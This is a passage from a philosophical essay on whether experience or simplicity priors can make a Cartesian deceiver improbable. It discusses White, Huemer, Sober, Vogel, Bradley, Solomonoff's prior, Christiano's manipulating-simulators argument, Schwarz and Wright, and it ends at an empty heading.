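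He reaches the same conclusion without numbers by imagining a "super-fake" hand, whose magical powers stop anyone from finding evidence that it is fake. Suppose Moore is about to raise his arm, and we are not yet justified in denying that he has a super-fake. If no hand appears, he doesn't have one. If a hand appears but looks suspicious, it isn't a super-fake either, since a super-fake would leave no such clue. If a hand appears and nothing looks suspicious, dogmatism implies that we are justified in believing it is real. So a dogmatist knows in advance that, whatever happens, we will be justified in denying that Moore has a super-fake. But then we seem to be justified before he raises his arm, which contradicts the starting assumption.

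The rules of probability similarly require a person's credence in a claim before an experiment to equal the average of the credences she would have after each possible result, weighted by how probable she thinks each result is. So a result can raise her credence that there is no deceiver only if another possible result would have lowered it.

White's theorem also creates a problem for the slogan that no evidence supports a deceiver. On a common account, evidence supports a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable. By that standard, almost everything the cook sees supports the hypothesis of a narrow deceiver who would have shown it to her. The guest's critics can still say that it raises the probability that a real kitchen gives her this experience by the same factor. That claim is weaker than the slogan, and it leaves open which of the two hypotheses was more probable to start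 with.

### What dogmatists reply

Nicholas Silins accepts White's ceiling but denies that it refutes dogmatism. He argues that a justified belief can require something without resting on it. For example, if experience justifies someone in believing that there is a hand in front of her, she also has justification for believing that she exists, but her belief about the hand doesn't rest on that. Moretti is unconvinced, because the obvious explanation of the ceiling is that confidence that there is a hand does rest on confidence that it isn't a fake. Even if Silins is right, the cook must already have been entitled to her confidence that there was no narrow deceiver, and his reply doesn't explain what entitled her to it.

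Pryor prefers to change the way we represent confidence. In *Problems for Credulism*, he distinguishes two ways new evidence can weaken old evidence. Ernie says a pet named Precious is a bird, which supports the claim that Precious can fly. If Orna then says Precious is a dog, her evidence opposes Ernie's. If Ursula says only that Ernie is guessing, she undermines what he said without giving any reason to think Precious can't fly.

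Ordinary credences can hardly represent someone who has no view about whether anything undermines her evidence. *A Puzzle for Dogmatism* gives an example in which a table is equally likely to be red or white, and the light independently has a 1/3 chance of being red. Assume that the table looks red if either it or the light is red. Seeing red then rules out only a white table in white light, which had a probability of 1/3. The probability that the table is red rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but the probability of a red light, which would undermine the experience, also rises, from 1/3 to 1/2.

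According to Moretti, Pryor's remedy is a different kind of credence, which allows a person's credences in a claim and in its denial to add up to less than 1. The cook might then start with 0.1 for "a being is deceiving me" and 0.2 for "no being is deceiving me", and leave the remaining 0.7 uncommitted. Looking at her hands could raise the second number, as dogmatists want. But a narrow deceiver would have given her the same experience, so we need an explanation of why the uncommitted credence should go to "no being is deceiving me". Dogmatism implies that it should, but critics of dogmatism will not accept that as an explanation.

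Weatherson (2014) generalises the problem in *Probability and Scepticism*. Let E now be all the cook's evidence, and H a conclusion that goes beyond it. The hypothesis "E is true and H is false" covers deception and every other way she could have this evidence and be wrong about H. It implies each part of E, so learning each part makes it more probable. Yet she seems to know that it is false. Weatherson argues that she must either have known this before any experience, or have changed her credences in some way other than conditionalisation. Conditionalisation is the rule that, after learning E, your credence in any claim should equal your earlier credence in it on the supposition that E is true.

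Weatherson suspects that we should give up conditionalisation as a universal rule. He compares it to the rule that, after learning E, you should believe H only if you already believed "if E, then H". Someone following that rule would have to work out at the start of inquiry what every possible piece of evidence supports, and then only collect evidence and read off the conclusions. Weatherson finds this very implausible, because we sometimes have to get the evidence before we can see what it supports.

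That is a good description of a doctor facing an unfamiliar disease. It fits the case of the deceiver less well, because the cook can easily imagine her evidence in advance and ask how probable a deceiver would be if she had it. Also, a bookmaker who knew that she planned to depart from the rule could guarantee her a loss by offering her a series of bets that each looked fair to her at the time.

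Another possibility is to change the logic. The usual proof of White's result assumes that every claim is either true or not true, which intuitionists deny. Jehle and Weatherson (2012) explore this option in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, and the result fails if one bases probability on intuitionistic logic. But Weatherson expects that most philosophers will be unwilling to give up classical logic to avoid the result.

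Moretti keeps both logic and conditionalisation. He points out that White's E is the claim "it appears to me that this is a hand", whereas the dogmatist's evidence is the experience itself, which represents that *this is a hand*. White's claim would be true if the hand were fake, but what the experience represents would not. Moretti therefore thinks the experience alone can count against the hand's being fake, even though the belief that one is having the experience counts in favour of it. White finds it obvious that the experience and the belief should have the same effect. Moretti agrees with White that someone who has the experience and also believes that she is having it should become less confident that the hand isn't fake. His reply therefore helps the cook only until her guest asks how she knows that her experience isn't misleading, because the question makes her think about her experience.

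### Huemer's static

The theorem applies only if the deceiver hypothesis implies the experience. Huemer argues that a broad deceiver hypothesis hardly predicts our kind of experience. He wrote a program that randomly assigned one of 16.7 million colours to each point in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and used it to generate 200 images. They all looked like static. When he showed them at ten per second, a viewer could see that the picture was changing but couldn't have recognised an image that came up again. The number of possible images has more than seven million digits, and hardly any of these images look like a picture of anything.

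Scientists who could stimulate a brain in any way they liked could produce any sequence of experiences. If every possible sequence is equally probable, the brain will almost certainly experience something like static. Our experience seems to be of tables, rivers and other lasting things, so on that assumption it is overwhelming evidence against the broad hypothesis that we are such brains.

A sceptic will object that scientists have reasons for what they do. Huemer accepts this and asks how many kinds of scientist would give a brain the experiences of an ordinary life.

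- **Aims.** They might want to produce pleasure, or the sensation of purple, or a simulation that is funny, beautiful or morally improving. Very few possible aims would lead them to simulate a dull life in a society less advanced than their own.
- **Equipment.** Most machines would sometimes break down, pause to calculate, or fail to fill in a place before the brain looked there.
- **Skill.** The program would be more complicated than any we know of, yet nobody inside it ever notices a bug. Huemer remarks that he can't write a hundred lines of code without one.

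He doesn't give a figure, but he thinks the great majority of possible vats would give experiences unlike ours. This version of the argument is more realistic than the one about static, but weaker. If a tenth of the possible aims, a tenth of the machines and a tenth of the programmers were suitable, one vat in a thousand would give experiences like ours, which is a low probability but well above zero.

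Descartes's demon needs no equipment and makes no programming errors, so what it shows us depends only on its aims. Its main aim is to make us believe falsehoods, and if it showed us static, we would form no beliefs about tables and rivers at all. A deceiver is therefore more likely than a random machine to give us coherent experiences. But it could deceive us with very many different coherent experiences. It could have shown the cook two suns, or a kitchen where water boils when she sings to it, and the kitchen she actually experiences is only one of its options.

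The real-world hypothesis doesn't predict the specific details of your experience either. Reliable senses could have shown you life on Mars, or in the twenty-sixth century, or as an octopus, rather than a yellow tablecloth. Huemer agrees that both broad hypotheses make any such detail very improbable. He instead compares how well they predict general features of experience, such as the fact that it seems to show lasting objects and contains no apparent bugs or delays. He claims that the real-world hypothesis predicts these much better.

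But a real world could also have been chaotic, with properties scattered at random, and accurate senses would then have given us something like static. Huemer concedes that the real-world hypothesis has to include lasting objects that obey laws, but replies that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis does too, since the brain, the vat and the computer must all last and work in a regular way. Once both hypotheses include this assumption, we should expect orderly experience in the real world, whereas a vat in an orderly laboratory still might not produce any.

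This reply is convincing for the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis but less so for the demon hypothesis. A spirit without a body doesn't need a world of lasting objects, so the real-world hypothesis has to assume a lawful world while the demon hypothesis doesn't. The comparison then depends on whether a lawful world is less surprising than a demon who imitates one, and Huemer's argument about laboratories doesn't settle that.

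His argument does apply to the demon's constancy. In a real world, the table should go on holding up the glass. A deceiver could change any regularity at any moment, so each ordinary day is a small test that the broad deceiver might have failed. Suppose a capricious being is as likely as not to alter something noticeable on any given day. The probability that it would alter nothing noticeable for ten days in a row is 1/1,024, and for thirty days it is less than one in a billion. A being who never wanted to alter anything would pass every test, but the broad hypothesis doesn't specify such a being.

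### Moving the improbability

A sceptic can make the hypothesis narrower by adding that the being wants to give us exactly the experience we have. The hypothesis then predicts our experience perfectly. But if B is the broad hypothesis, the narrow one is "B and E", and its prior is:

P(B and E) = P(B) × P(E | B)

If the broad deceiver was unlikely to give us this experience, that same low probability makes the narrow deceiver improbable from the start. Huemer compares this to pushing down a bump in a rug, which comes up somewhere else. He puts the point more plainly when answering questions about his book *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, saying that there is "no free lunch" because adding the assumption lowers the prior by at least the ratio by which it raises the likelihood.

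He adds that experience could have favoured the scientists. If our lives had maximised pleasure, beauty or intellectual interest, we would have had some evidence that somebody had designed them. Experience can therefore count for or against deceivers who have a particular purpose, such as giving us pleasure.

A small example shows how White and Huemer can both be right. Suppose the cook starts with a credence of 0.5 that the world is real and 0.5 that a broad deceiver controls her experience. Only 1,000 streams of experience are possible, and a deceiver would pick one of them at random. The real world gives the stream E, the one she actually has, with probability 0.5. Then:

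P(E) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.2505

| Hypothesis | Before E | Probability of E if it is true | After E |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world is real | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| The world is real and gives her E | 0.25 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Broad deceiver | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Narrow deceiver, who gives her E | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.002 |

The probability of the broad deceiver falls from 0.5 to about 0.002, as Huemer claims. The probability of the narrow deceiver rises from 0.0005 to about 0.002, as White's theorem implies. The two end up equal because, once the cook has E, the only deceiver still possible is one who gives her E. The odds in favour of the real world are 500 to 1 whichever description she uses.

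In the example, White's ceiling is the 0.9995 credence the cook gave at the start to there being no narrow deceiver. She finishes with a credence of 0.998 that the world is real, which is below that ceiling. She based the 0.9995 only on the assumption that a deceiver would have had 1,000 streams to choose from, not on evidence. The hypothesis of a narrow deceiver can never have a higher prior than the experience it implies, so the more specific that experience is, the lower the hypothesis's prior must be.

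A sceptic could skip the broad deceiver and give the narrow one a prior of 0.5. The theorem allows this, and experience would never correct it. Huemer can only ask why anyone should assume in advance that a deceiver, if there is one, is almost certain to choose this one stream of experience.

### Planets, fossils and coins

Scientists also encounter narrow hypotheses, and Huemer thinks they reject them for the same reason. He imagines a philosopher who hears that Newton has explained the orbits of the planets by gravity and proposes instead that God moves the planets directly, by will, and happens to choose paths that fit Kepler's laws. Nobody in Newton's day would have doubted that God could do this, but people would have laughed at the theory.

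According to Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the sun as the earth is, so its year should last about 1.88 of our years, and it does. Newton derived the law from his theory of gravity. A God who moved Mars by will could have given it a year of any length, or kept it to Kepler's laws until New Year's Day and then sent it somewhere else. The actual orbit is therefore much more probable on Newton's theory than on the philosopher's. Huemer's argument also supports a stronger reply to Cotes than Newton gave: the phenomena count against an invisible hand that could have pushed the planets anywhere.

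A theory can be strange without being weak in this way. Copernicus denied what everyone seemed to see, that the sun goes round the earth. But his theory explained why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, and it could not have explained just any motion. If Mars had never appeared to do this, that would have counted against his theory.

The English naturalist Philip Henry Gosse proposed a narrow hypothesis about the whole past in *Omphalos* (1857), whose title is Greek for "navel". To reconcile geology with a recent creation, he argued that God would have created living things partway through their natural cycles, with traces of earlier stages that had never taken place. The first trees would have had rings and Adam would have had a navel. The new earth would likewise have contained the fossils of animals that had never lived. Although he did not think of God as a deceiver, the clergyman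 Charles Kingsley protested that Gosse's theory would have God write a lie in the rocks.

Gosse holds that God made the earth recently with every sign of a long history, so no fossil can count against him. A broader hypothesis, that God made the earth recently but with an unspecified appearance, makes the fossils improbable, because God could have made rocks without them. Gosse's added claim about the earth's appearance makes the fossils expected, but it lowers the prior probability of his hypothesis correspondingly. The fossils also fit a creation 6,000 years ago no better than one last Thursday, so his preferred date must share the probability of recent creation with every other recent date.

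Gosse would answer that he hadn't added anything arbitrary. He thought any creation had to look old, because a mature tree without rings would not be a proper tree. If so, he could add the appearance of age to his hypothesis without lowering its prior. This argument has some force for tree rings but much less for fossils, because the earth could support trees and people without the bones of extinct reptiles under them. Similarly, a sceptic who could show that any deceiver would have to give us this sort of experience would have answered Huemer.

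Many statisticians measure the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, and critics use a version of the demon to argue that this is a bad measure. Suppose a coin is tossed ten times and lands in a particular order of heads and tails. If the coin is fair, the probability of that exact order is 1/1,024. If a demon fixed every toss to produce that order, the probability is 1. By the likelihood ratio, the data then seem to favour the demon by 1,024 to 1, and they would do so whatever order had come up.

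Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon'*, answers that the method compares only hypotheses within one statistical model. The standard model of coin-tossing assumes that the coin has the same chance of heads on every toss. That model excludes a demon who decides each toss separately, so the method doesn't favour the demon over the fair coin. Someone could combine it with a model that includes the demon, but would need prior probabilities to weight the two, and Lew expects anyone would give the demon a very low one. He also sees no reason for a sensible analyst to include a demon at all.

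Leaving the demon out of the model is good practice, but it doesn't show there is no demon, so the reply about priors matters more. The arithmetic follows Huemer's. There are 1,024 possible orders and one narrow demon for each. If the narrow demons share the broad demon's prior equally, each has 1/1,024 of it, which exactly cancels the advantage of 1,024 to 1.

Lew makes a related point with an urn whose balls are either all of one unknown colour or of 201 different colours. Suppose you draw a blue ball. The hypothesis that all the balls are blue makes this draw certain, so it seems far better supported than the hypothesis of a mixed urn, but you thought of blue only because you had just seen it. If you ask instead whether the urn holds one colour or many, you learn nothing from a single draw, since one ball has only one colour, but you can learn a great deal from a second.

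The coin example also shows a limit to Huemer's argument. If a broad demon picks a sequence of ten tosses at random, each sequence has a probability of 1/1,024, the same as with a fair coin. The tosses therefore can't favour a fair coin over the demon, however many there are. But ten heads in a row favour the hypothesis that the coin has two heads over the broad demon by 1,024 to 1. Experience counts against a deceiver who might have done anything only if the rival hypothesis makes that experience more probable than the deceiver hypothesis does.

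### Unlikely, or simply unknown?

Huemer needs at least a rough limit on the probability that a deceiver would give us experiences like ours. The philosopher Elliott Sober has denied that we can set one in a similar case, the inference from the structure of the eye to a designer. People who make this inference claim that the eye would be probable if a designer had made it. Sober objects that they can't know this without independent evidence about what the designer wants and can do. Eyes like ours would be probable if the designer wanted them but very improbable if it disliked them, and we don't know which to expect. The objection applies equally to the claim that the cook's experience would be *improbable* if a deceiver had produced it.

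The worked example shows how much depends on this. The priors are still even, and the real world still gives E with probability 0.5.

| Probability that a deceiver would give her E | Odds after E, real world to deceiver |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 |

Huemer would say that the cook should spread her credence over all the aims a deceiver might have, which would bring the probability close to the first row. Sober denies that ignorance of a being's aims is a reason to treat them all as equally likely. Huemer sees the value of independent information when he discusses God. He thinks a theist may reasonably say that a good God would make a good world, because the theory then predicts one thing rather than another. But such a theist must also explain why the world contains so much evil.

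Sober's objection is strongest against precise figures. We can't calculate how many demons would choose to show us a kitchen rather than static, and Huemer's division of scientists by aims, equipment and skill is only one way to count them. It is less clear that we know nothing about what a deceiver would do. Someone who hears that an unknown person has typed a hundred letters knows little about the typist's aims, but would still be foolish to bet at even odds that they are the first hundred letters of *Hamlet*. Sober could reply that we know something about typists but nothing comparable about beings who control people's experience.

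If the likelihood is unknown, the sceptic can't escape the problem by turning to the narrow deceiver. That hypothesis predicts E with certainty, but its prior is also unknown, because it is the broad deceiver's prior multiplied by the probability that such a being would choose E. Huemer observes that ignorance of such probabilities would show only that we can't tell whether our beliefs about the world are justified, not that they are unjustified. A sceptic who says that the cook has no good reason to believe in her kitchen would need to show that the odds are poor. The cook can't yet show that they are good, because her experience gives her 500 to 1 only if she may assume that a deceiver was unlikely to choose that experience.

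## Why should a deceiver start with a low probability?

If a deceiving being would have given the cook exactly the experience she has, that experience can't make the being less probable. She can think such a being improbable only if she had grounds to think so before she looked, and those grounds can't come from anything she has seen.

### Dividing up the possibilities

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, so the cook's answer depends on how she lists them. If she lists only the real world and a deceiver, each gets 1/2. If she counts demons and scientists with vats separately, the real world gets 1/3 and deceivers get 2/3. If she then divides the real world into one with life on other planets and one without, the real world and deceivers get 1/2 each again.

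Huemer discusses a standard example of this problem. Someone travels 100 miles, taking between one and two hours, so their average speed is between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If all durations are equally likely, the probability that the journey took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But if all speeds are equally likely, the probability is 2/3, because a journey of an hour and a half has an average speed of about 66.7 miles per hour, and two thirds of the possible speeds are faster than that.

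Huemer chooses 2/3 because, over a fixed distance, speed causally explains duration. His rule is to spread probability evenly over the explanatory variable. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires facts about the case. A coach driver with a timetable picks a speed that will get the coach there on time, so the planned duration explains the speed, and the answer for that journey could be 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about how deceivers come to exist can't tell which variable is explanatory, and so can't apply the rule to them.

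Huemer uses indifference mainly to estimate what a deceiver would show us. He admits that he has very little idea how probable the real-world hypothesis is before any evidence. He says only that there is no reason to give the broad vat hypothesis a vastly higher prior, since the two are about equally simple and general. So on his account the broad deceiver may start with roughly the same probability as the real-world hypothesis. Only the narrow deceiver starts with a low probability, because it would have to choose this experience out of so many. A cook who shares Sober's doubts about guessing a deceiver's choices can't get a low prior from Huemer's account.

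It would be worse to spread probability evenly over every complete way the world could be, because she could then learn nothing from experience about what she hasn't observed. Eleven coin tosses have 2,048 possible sequences. If all are equally probable, seeing ten heads in a row leaves two sequences, and the eleventh toss is still as likely to be tails as heads. The same would be true after ten thousand heads. Anyone who expects the future to resemble the past must have given some worlds a higher probability than others from the start, usually the simple ones.

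### What a deceiver has to copy

Many philosophers think a deceiver is a more complicated explanation than a real kitchen. The reason isn't obvious, since "a demon did it" is very short. Jonathan Vogel's *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990) gives an influential answer, which Hasan's *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (2018) sets out and criticises.

Vogel considers a computer that matches the ordinary world item by item. Where a draught from the window would stir a sheet of paper, a "wind" file activates a "paper" file, and the two files cause the feelings and sights that the draught and the paper would have caused. Vogel argues that this hypothesis needs more laws than the ordinary one, although it seems to have exactly as many parts. Two objects can't be in the same place at once, and he takes this to follow from what it is to be an object in space. But two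 files can share whatever property stands in for place, so the computer hypothesis needs an extra law to prevent this.

Hasan doubts the example, because objects may keep each other out only through forces between their particles, and those forces could have been different. Vogel has a better example from geometry. If the pan is one metre from the sink and the sink is two metres from the door, the pan can't be more than three metres from the door. But nothing in the nature of a computer prevents it from storing one, two and five for these distances.

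Vogel's argument has some force against computers but no clear force against a demon with a good grasp of geometry. Suppose Descartes's demon imagines a kitchen in space and never makes a mistake about geometry. It can't then imagine the pan five metres from the door, so its thoughts need no extra law to keep the distances consistent. Kevin McCain replied in Vogel's defence that the demon still has to choose this plan and stick to it, and might not have done so. Hasan answers that the real world might not have had its present layout either, or might not have kept it.

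Hasan's own argument is based on how things look. A round plate looks elliptical from most angles, circular from directly above and like a line from the edge. One shape and the geometry of perspective explain all these appearances. If a computer produced them by matching each viewpoint to its own image, it would need a separate rule for each viewpoint. The computer could instead store the shape and calculate the images, but then the hypothesis would include the geometry of the ordinary explanation and a computer as well.

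Anyone who tries to say how the demon behaves faces the same choice. Chen (2020), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, observes that deceiver hypotheses stop looking simple once someone spells them out. The ordinary view can rely on simple laws of physics and a starting state. Chen asks what laws describe the demon's actions, and whether the deception has any physical model. A sceptic could answer that the demon always shows us what the laws of physics would have produced. The hypothesis then includes physics, as the content of the demon's plan, and adds a demon. If the sceptic gives no law, the hypothesis is merely broad, because it doesn't predict what the cook will see next. Chen thinks simplicity doesn't help against certain sceptical theories that come out of physics itself, but these contain no demon.

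Some philosophers, including Michael Bergmann, hold that the demon explains our sensory experience as well as the ordinary view does, but Lycan (2025) disputes this. Even if Lycan is right, the cook still has to show that the better explanation is also more probable.

### Does simpler mean likelier?

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, thinks simplicity makes a theory more convenient for us but gives us no reason to think it true. The cook can't answer that simple theories have usually turned out well, because a deceiver could have arranged that record. James Beebe concluded in *The abductivist reply to skepticism* (2009) that most appeals to explanation against the sceptic fail for obvious reasons. On the versions he thought survived, we can know without experience that simpler explanations are more probable, but he said their defenders had yet to show how.

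Beebe (2017), in *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*, later found some help for them in the sceptic's own argument. In the case of the zoo visitor, "the animal is a lion" conflicts with "the animal is a zebra" just as much as "it is a painted mule" does, but nobody finds the lion hypothesis troubling. Beebe says the mule hypothesis troubles us because it would explain the stripes. A sceptic who chooses hypotheses for what they explain can hardly say that explanation has no bearing on what to believe. This is a fair point against a sceptic who dismisses explanation altogether, but not against one who agrees that a hypothesis must explain the evidence to be worth considering and denies only that the simpler of two such hypotheses is more likely to be true.

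Reynolds, in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, thinks the cook shouldn't have compared her belief with the deceiver as rival explanations. He believes the sceptic misleads us into treating perceptual beliefs as inferences to the best explanation, when perception justifies them without any such inference. He may be right about how her belief is justified, but White's theorem applies whether or not she infers anything, so she still needs a low prior for the narrow deceiver.

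Briesen tries to prove the point for one kind of deceiver that arguments about meaning don't rule out, one who took over recently. The story that the cook's brain was moved to a vat five minutes ago includes the whole ordinary explanation of the cook's earlier life and adds a claim about the vat. Adding a claim that isn't certain lowers the probability. If the ordinary explanation has a probability of 0.8 and the vat claim has an independent probability of 0.1, the probability of both is 0.08.

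But the cook's view includes the claim that nobody moved her brain, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. This is higher than 0.08 only because 0.1 is less than 0.9. If a recent move to a vat had a probability of 0.9, the same calculation would favour the vat by nine to one. Briesen sees that he must add something to each explanation to make them incompatible, and he says there is no reason to think the sceptic's addition more probable than the other. But the sceptic and the cook disagree about whether there is such a reason.

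Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, grants that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors and asks how much this helps. He imagines levels of deception. At the first level, there is one universe, roughly as it appears, and nobody simulates another. At the second, someone in that universe builds a simulation with deceived people inside. At the third, those people build a simulation of their own, and so on without end. The probabilities of these infinitely many levels have to add up to 1, so they can't all be equal. Bradley thinks the only non-arbitrary distribution falls steadily from the first level.

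The probabilities may fall steadily from one level to the next without falling steeply. If each level is half as probable as the one before, the first has probability 1/2 and all the levels of deception together have the other 1/2. If each is 99% as probable as the one before, the first is still the most probable single level, but its probability is only 0.01.

Bradley also considers that more complicated hypotheses come in more versions. For example, if we ask whether Newton's laws hold, one universe gives two possibilities. Two universes give four, since the laws may hold in both, only the first, only the second, or neither. If the one-universe and two-universe hypotheses start with equal total probability, each two-universe version is half as probable as each one-universe version. This reasoning makes any particular deceiver less probable, but it doesn't change the total probability of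 deceivers, and the qualifier covers all of them. Bradley concludes that scepticism remains a serious alternative, though he allows that several modest arguments might together make a stronger case against it.

### Counting the bits

In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave simplicity an exact measure that falls much more steeply. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a stream of observations as binary digits, or bits. A program of *n* bits gets the weight 2<sup>−n</sup>, so every extra bit halves it. To see why this is a kind of probability, imagine writing programs by tossing a coin for each digit. A given 10-bit program would turn up with probability 1/1,024. The prior probability of a stream that begins with the observations x is the total weight of the programs that print it:

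M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−length(p)</sup>, summed over every program p whose output begins with x

No program may be the opening part of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.

Suppose a program R runs the laws of physics from some starting state, finds the cook in the result and prints her experiences. A deceiver who shows her the same things needs some rule for what to show, and the obvious rule is R. The deceiver program then contains R, a description of the being, and an instruction to give the cook R's output and hide the being's own surroundings. If the description and the instruction add 20 bits, the odds against this deceiver are about a million to one, and if they add 40 bits, about a trillion to one. Twenty bits is less than three typed characters, and a working description of a mind that can run a universe would surely take far more.

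This also improves on Bradley's result for the total. If every deceiver program of this kind must begin with the same 20 bits, meaning "a being arranges what follows", then all of them together get at most a millionth of the weight that R has on its own. This limit holds however many motives and designs the rest of the program might describe, because they all share the weight that remains after the opening bits.

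However, length depends on the programming language. Someone could write a language in which a single digit stands for "a demon arranges what follows" and it takes 50 digits to leave the demon out. Defenders of Solomonoff's prior usually answer that enough evidence will outweigh the choice of language. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so the choice can favour a hypothesis by only a fixed amount. This answer works for most purposes, but it fails for a narrow deceiver. No amount of evidence changes the odds between that being and the real world, so any advantage either hypothesis got from the choice of language remains.

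The cook can reply that a language with a one-digit word for demons is absurdly contrived, and most people would agree. But then the low prior depends on their judgement of which languages are natural, and the counting only makes that judgement precise. Someone who wants the prior only for prediction can avoid the dispute, because R and its demonic copy print the same thing and predict the same thermometer reading.

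### Beings inside short programs

The calculation was based on the assumption that a program has to describe a deceiver to contain one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that this may be false. A short program can describe a universe whose laws include nothing about minds, and minds may still develop in it, as they did in ours. For example, the rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, fit in a few lines, yet a large enough grid can carry out any computation.

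Suppose that beings in such a universe acquire enormous computing power. They work out that their universe is one of the programs in Solomonoff's prior, and that people elsewhere may use this prior to make important decisions. They can influence those people by controlling whatever part of their own universe counts as the program's output. First they print exactly what one of these people has observed so far, so that their program keeps its weight. Then, when an important decision comes, they print whatever will lead the person to make the prediction they want, and so to act as they want.

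This matters only if their program has enough weight, and Christiano makes the surprising claim that it might have more than the honest one. The honest program needs bits to specify the laws of physics and more bits to pick out one observer's data from the rest of the universe. The manipulators' program can need fewer bits to pick out an observer, because they would imitate only people who make important decisions that depend on the prior, and there may be few such people.

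Some invented figures show how the comparison works.

| | Honest program | Manipulators, few targets | Manipulators, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 400 bits | 420 bits | 420 bits |
| Finding the output in that universe | 300 bits | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| Share of effort spent on this person | none | 100 bits | 300 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 550 bits | 750 bits |

The manipulators outweigh the honest program by 2<sup>150</sup> to 1 if there are few targets, but the honest program outweighs them by 2<sup>50</sup> to 1 if there are many. Nobody knows the real figures, so we can conclude only that manipulators could dominate the prior.

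It also needs several other assumptions. Simple laws must quite often lead to intelligent life with computing power to spare. Some of these beings must care about what happens outside their universe and be able to act on it together. They must guess which programming language the victim's prior uses and where it looks for output, and the more guesses they divide their efforts among, the less weight they get. They must also be able to predict the victim well enough to make the deception worthwhile.

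One reply is that nobody can use Solomonoff's prior, because no computer can work out what every program will print. People could use only an approximation, and they could design it to penalise programs that take a long time to run. This would penalise the manipulators' program, which has to simulate their evolution and then their calculation of someone else's observations. But it would also penalise the program without manipulators, which has to simulate the history of our universe up to the cook. The penalty helps only if the manipulators' program is much slower.

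David Matolcsi argued in 2024 that the prior isn't essential to Christiano's argument. If distant civilisations often imitate people who are about to make momentous decisions, then anyone about to make one has some reason to suspect that she is an imitation, whatever prior she uses. On this reading, the argument depends on a claim about which civilisations exist and what they do, and one can dispute that claim directly.

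Either way, the cook is a poor target, because nothing of importance to another universe depends on her eggs and she doesn't knowingly use Solomonoff's prior. But Christiano gives the sceptic a motive for the deception, which Descartes did not. Huemer could say that very few possible aims would lead anyone to simulate an ordinary life, but wanting to influence someone who lives one is such an aim. So a simplicity prior gives a very low probability to a demon that someone adds to physics by hand, but it doesn't by itself exclude deceivers who arise from simple laws.

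### Low because rationality says so

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it is a mistake to look for a deeper ground. Some possible worlds are exactly like ours up to today, but everything in them turns into plum jam tomorrow. However we count them, worlds that break their past patterns are at least as numerous as worlds that keep them, and all our evidence fits both. Nobody should take that possibility seriously, so worlds that break their patterns must have had a far lower probability before any evidence.

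Schwarz says the same about worlds in which experience is misleading. In one such world, he has all the experiences of typing in a café but is actually standing on a battlefield directing Napoleon's troops. He holds that rationality requires negligible credence in scenarios where our empirical methods don't work, such as a lifelong simulation. He admits that this begs the question against anyone who believes we live in a simulation, but writes that "we shouldn't try to engage with a skeptic on their own ground."

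The comparison with plum jam is the strongest part of his case. Most people who worry about deceivers still expect water to boil at the usual temperature tomorrow. They can't get that expectation from the evidence alone, as the example of the eleven coin tosses showed. If they may favour orderly worlds without proof, they need to explain why they may not also favour worlds in which the senses work. A sceptic who also doubts tomorrow's boiling point is consistent, but can no longer claim that deceivers raise a special problem.

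Still, accepting one unproved preference doesn't mean accepting every other. A believer in astrology could make the same claim for astrology, just as they could borrow the externalist's defence of perception. Schwarz can reply that the senses are basic to all our inquiries and astrology isn't. That explains why we can't do without the preference, but not why it leads to the truth.

His requirement must also be limited to failures of the senses or instruments so general that no method could reveal them. The cook shouldn't treat the chance of a cracked thermometer or a trick by her brother as negligible. "Negligible" is also imprecise. One in a million and one in 10<sup>30</sup> are both negligible when she is boiling eggs, but they put very different limits on how sure she can be of anything.

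### Trust that every inquiry needs

In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), Crispin Wright tries to explain what gives us a right to such preferences. He starts from the fact that every inquiry takes something for granted. When the cook reads the thermometer, she presupposes that her eyes are working. If she doubted that, she would have to doubt whether the reading was worth taking. She could have her eyes tested, but then she would be presupposing that she could hear the optician and remember the result.

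Wright proposes that she is entitled to trust a presupposition under two conditions. She must have no sufficient reason to think it false, and any attempt to justify it must rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure. "No being is deceiving me" seems to meet both. "My brother hasn't touched the thermometer" fails the first once he has confessed, and it fails the second even before that, because she could have checked it by safer means. The presupposition that tea leaves show the future also fails the second, because anyone can compare the predictions with what happens.

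Another kind of entitlement in Wright's paper concerns cases where trust is the best strategy. A starving castaway finds unfamiliar fruit and has nothing else to eat. The fruit will save him if it is edible, and he will die if he doesn't eat it, so he is right to eat it. Likewise, trusting our senses is our only chance of learning about the world.

The castaway example also shows why the argument doesn't justify a low prior for deception. He should eat the fruit even if he thinks it has only a one in ten chance of being safe. His situation makes eating reasonable without making the fruit any less likely to be poisonous. Similarly, our need to trust our senses gives us a reason to act and inquire as if nobody were deceiving us, but no reason to think deception improbable. Carrie Jenkins objected in 2007 that Wright hadn't shown this acceptance to be rational in the sense that matters for knowledge.

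Wright can answer that the benefit he has in mind is true belief, the aim of inquiry, and not survival or a good dinner. This separates him from someone who keeps ordinary beliefs because they are comfortable. But a policy can offer the only chance of many true beliefs and still be very unlikely to produce them, as a lottery ticket can be someone's only chance of a fortune. Wright is also careful to speak of trust and not belief, since belief without evidence looks irrational. If the cook reasons with probabilities, though, trust isn't enough, because she needs a probability that there is a deceiver and Wright's conditions don't supply one.

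A cook can therefore appeal to entitlement to justify starting with her eyes and her thermometer and leaving the deceiver out of her inquiry, but not to decide how much to bet.

### Can the probability be zero?

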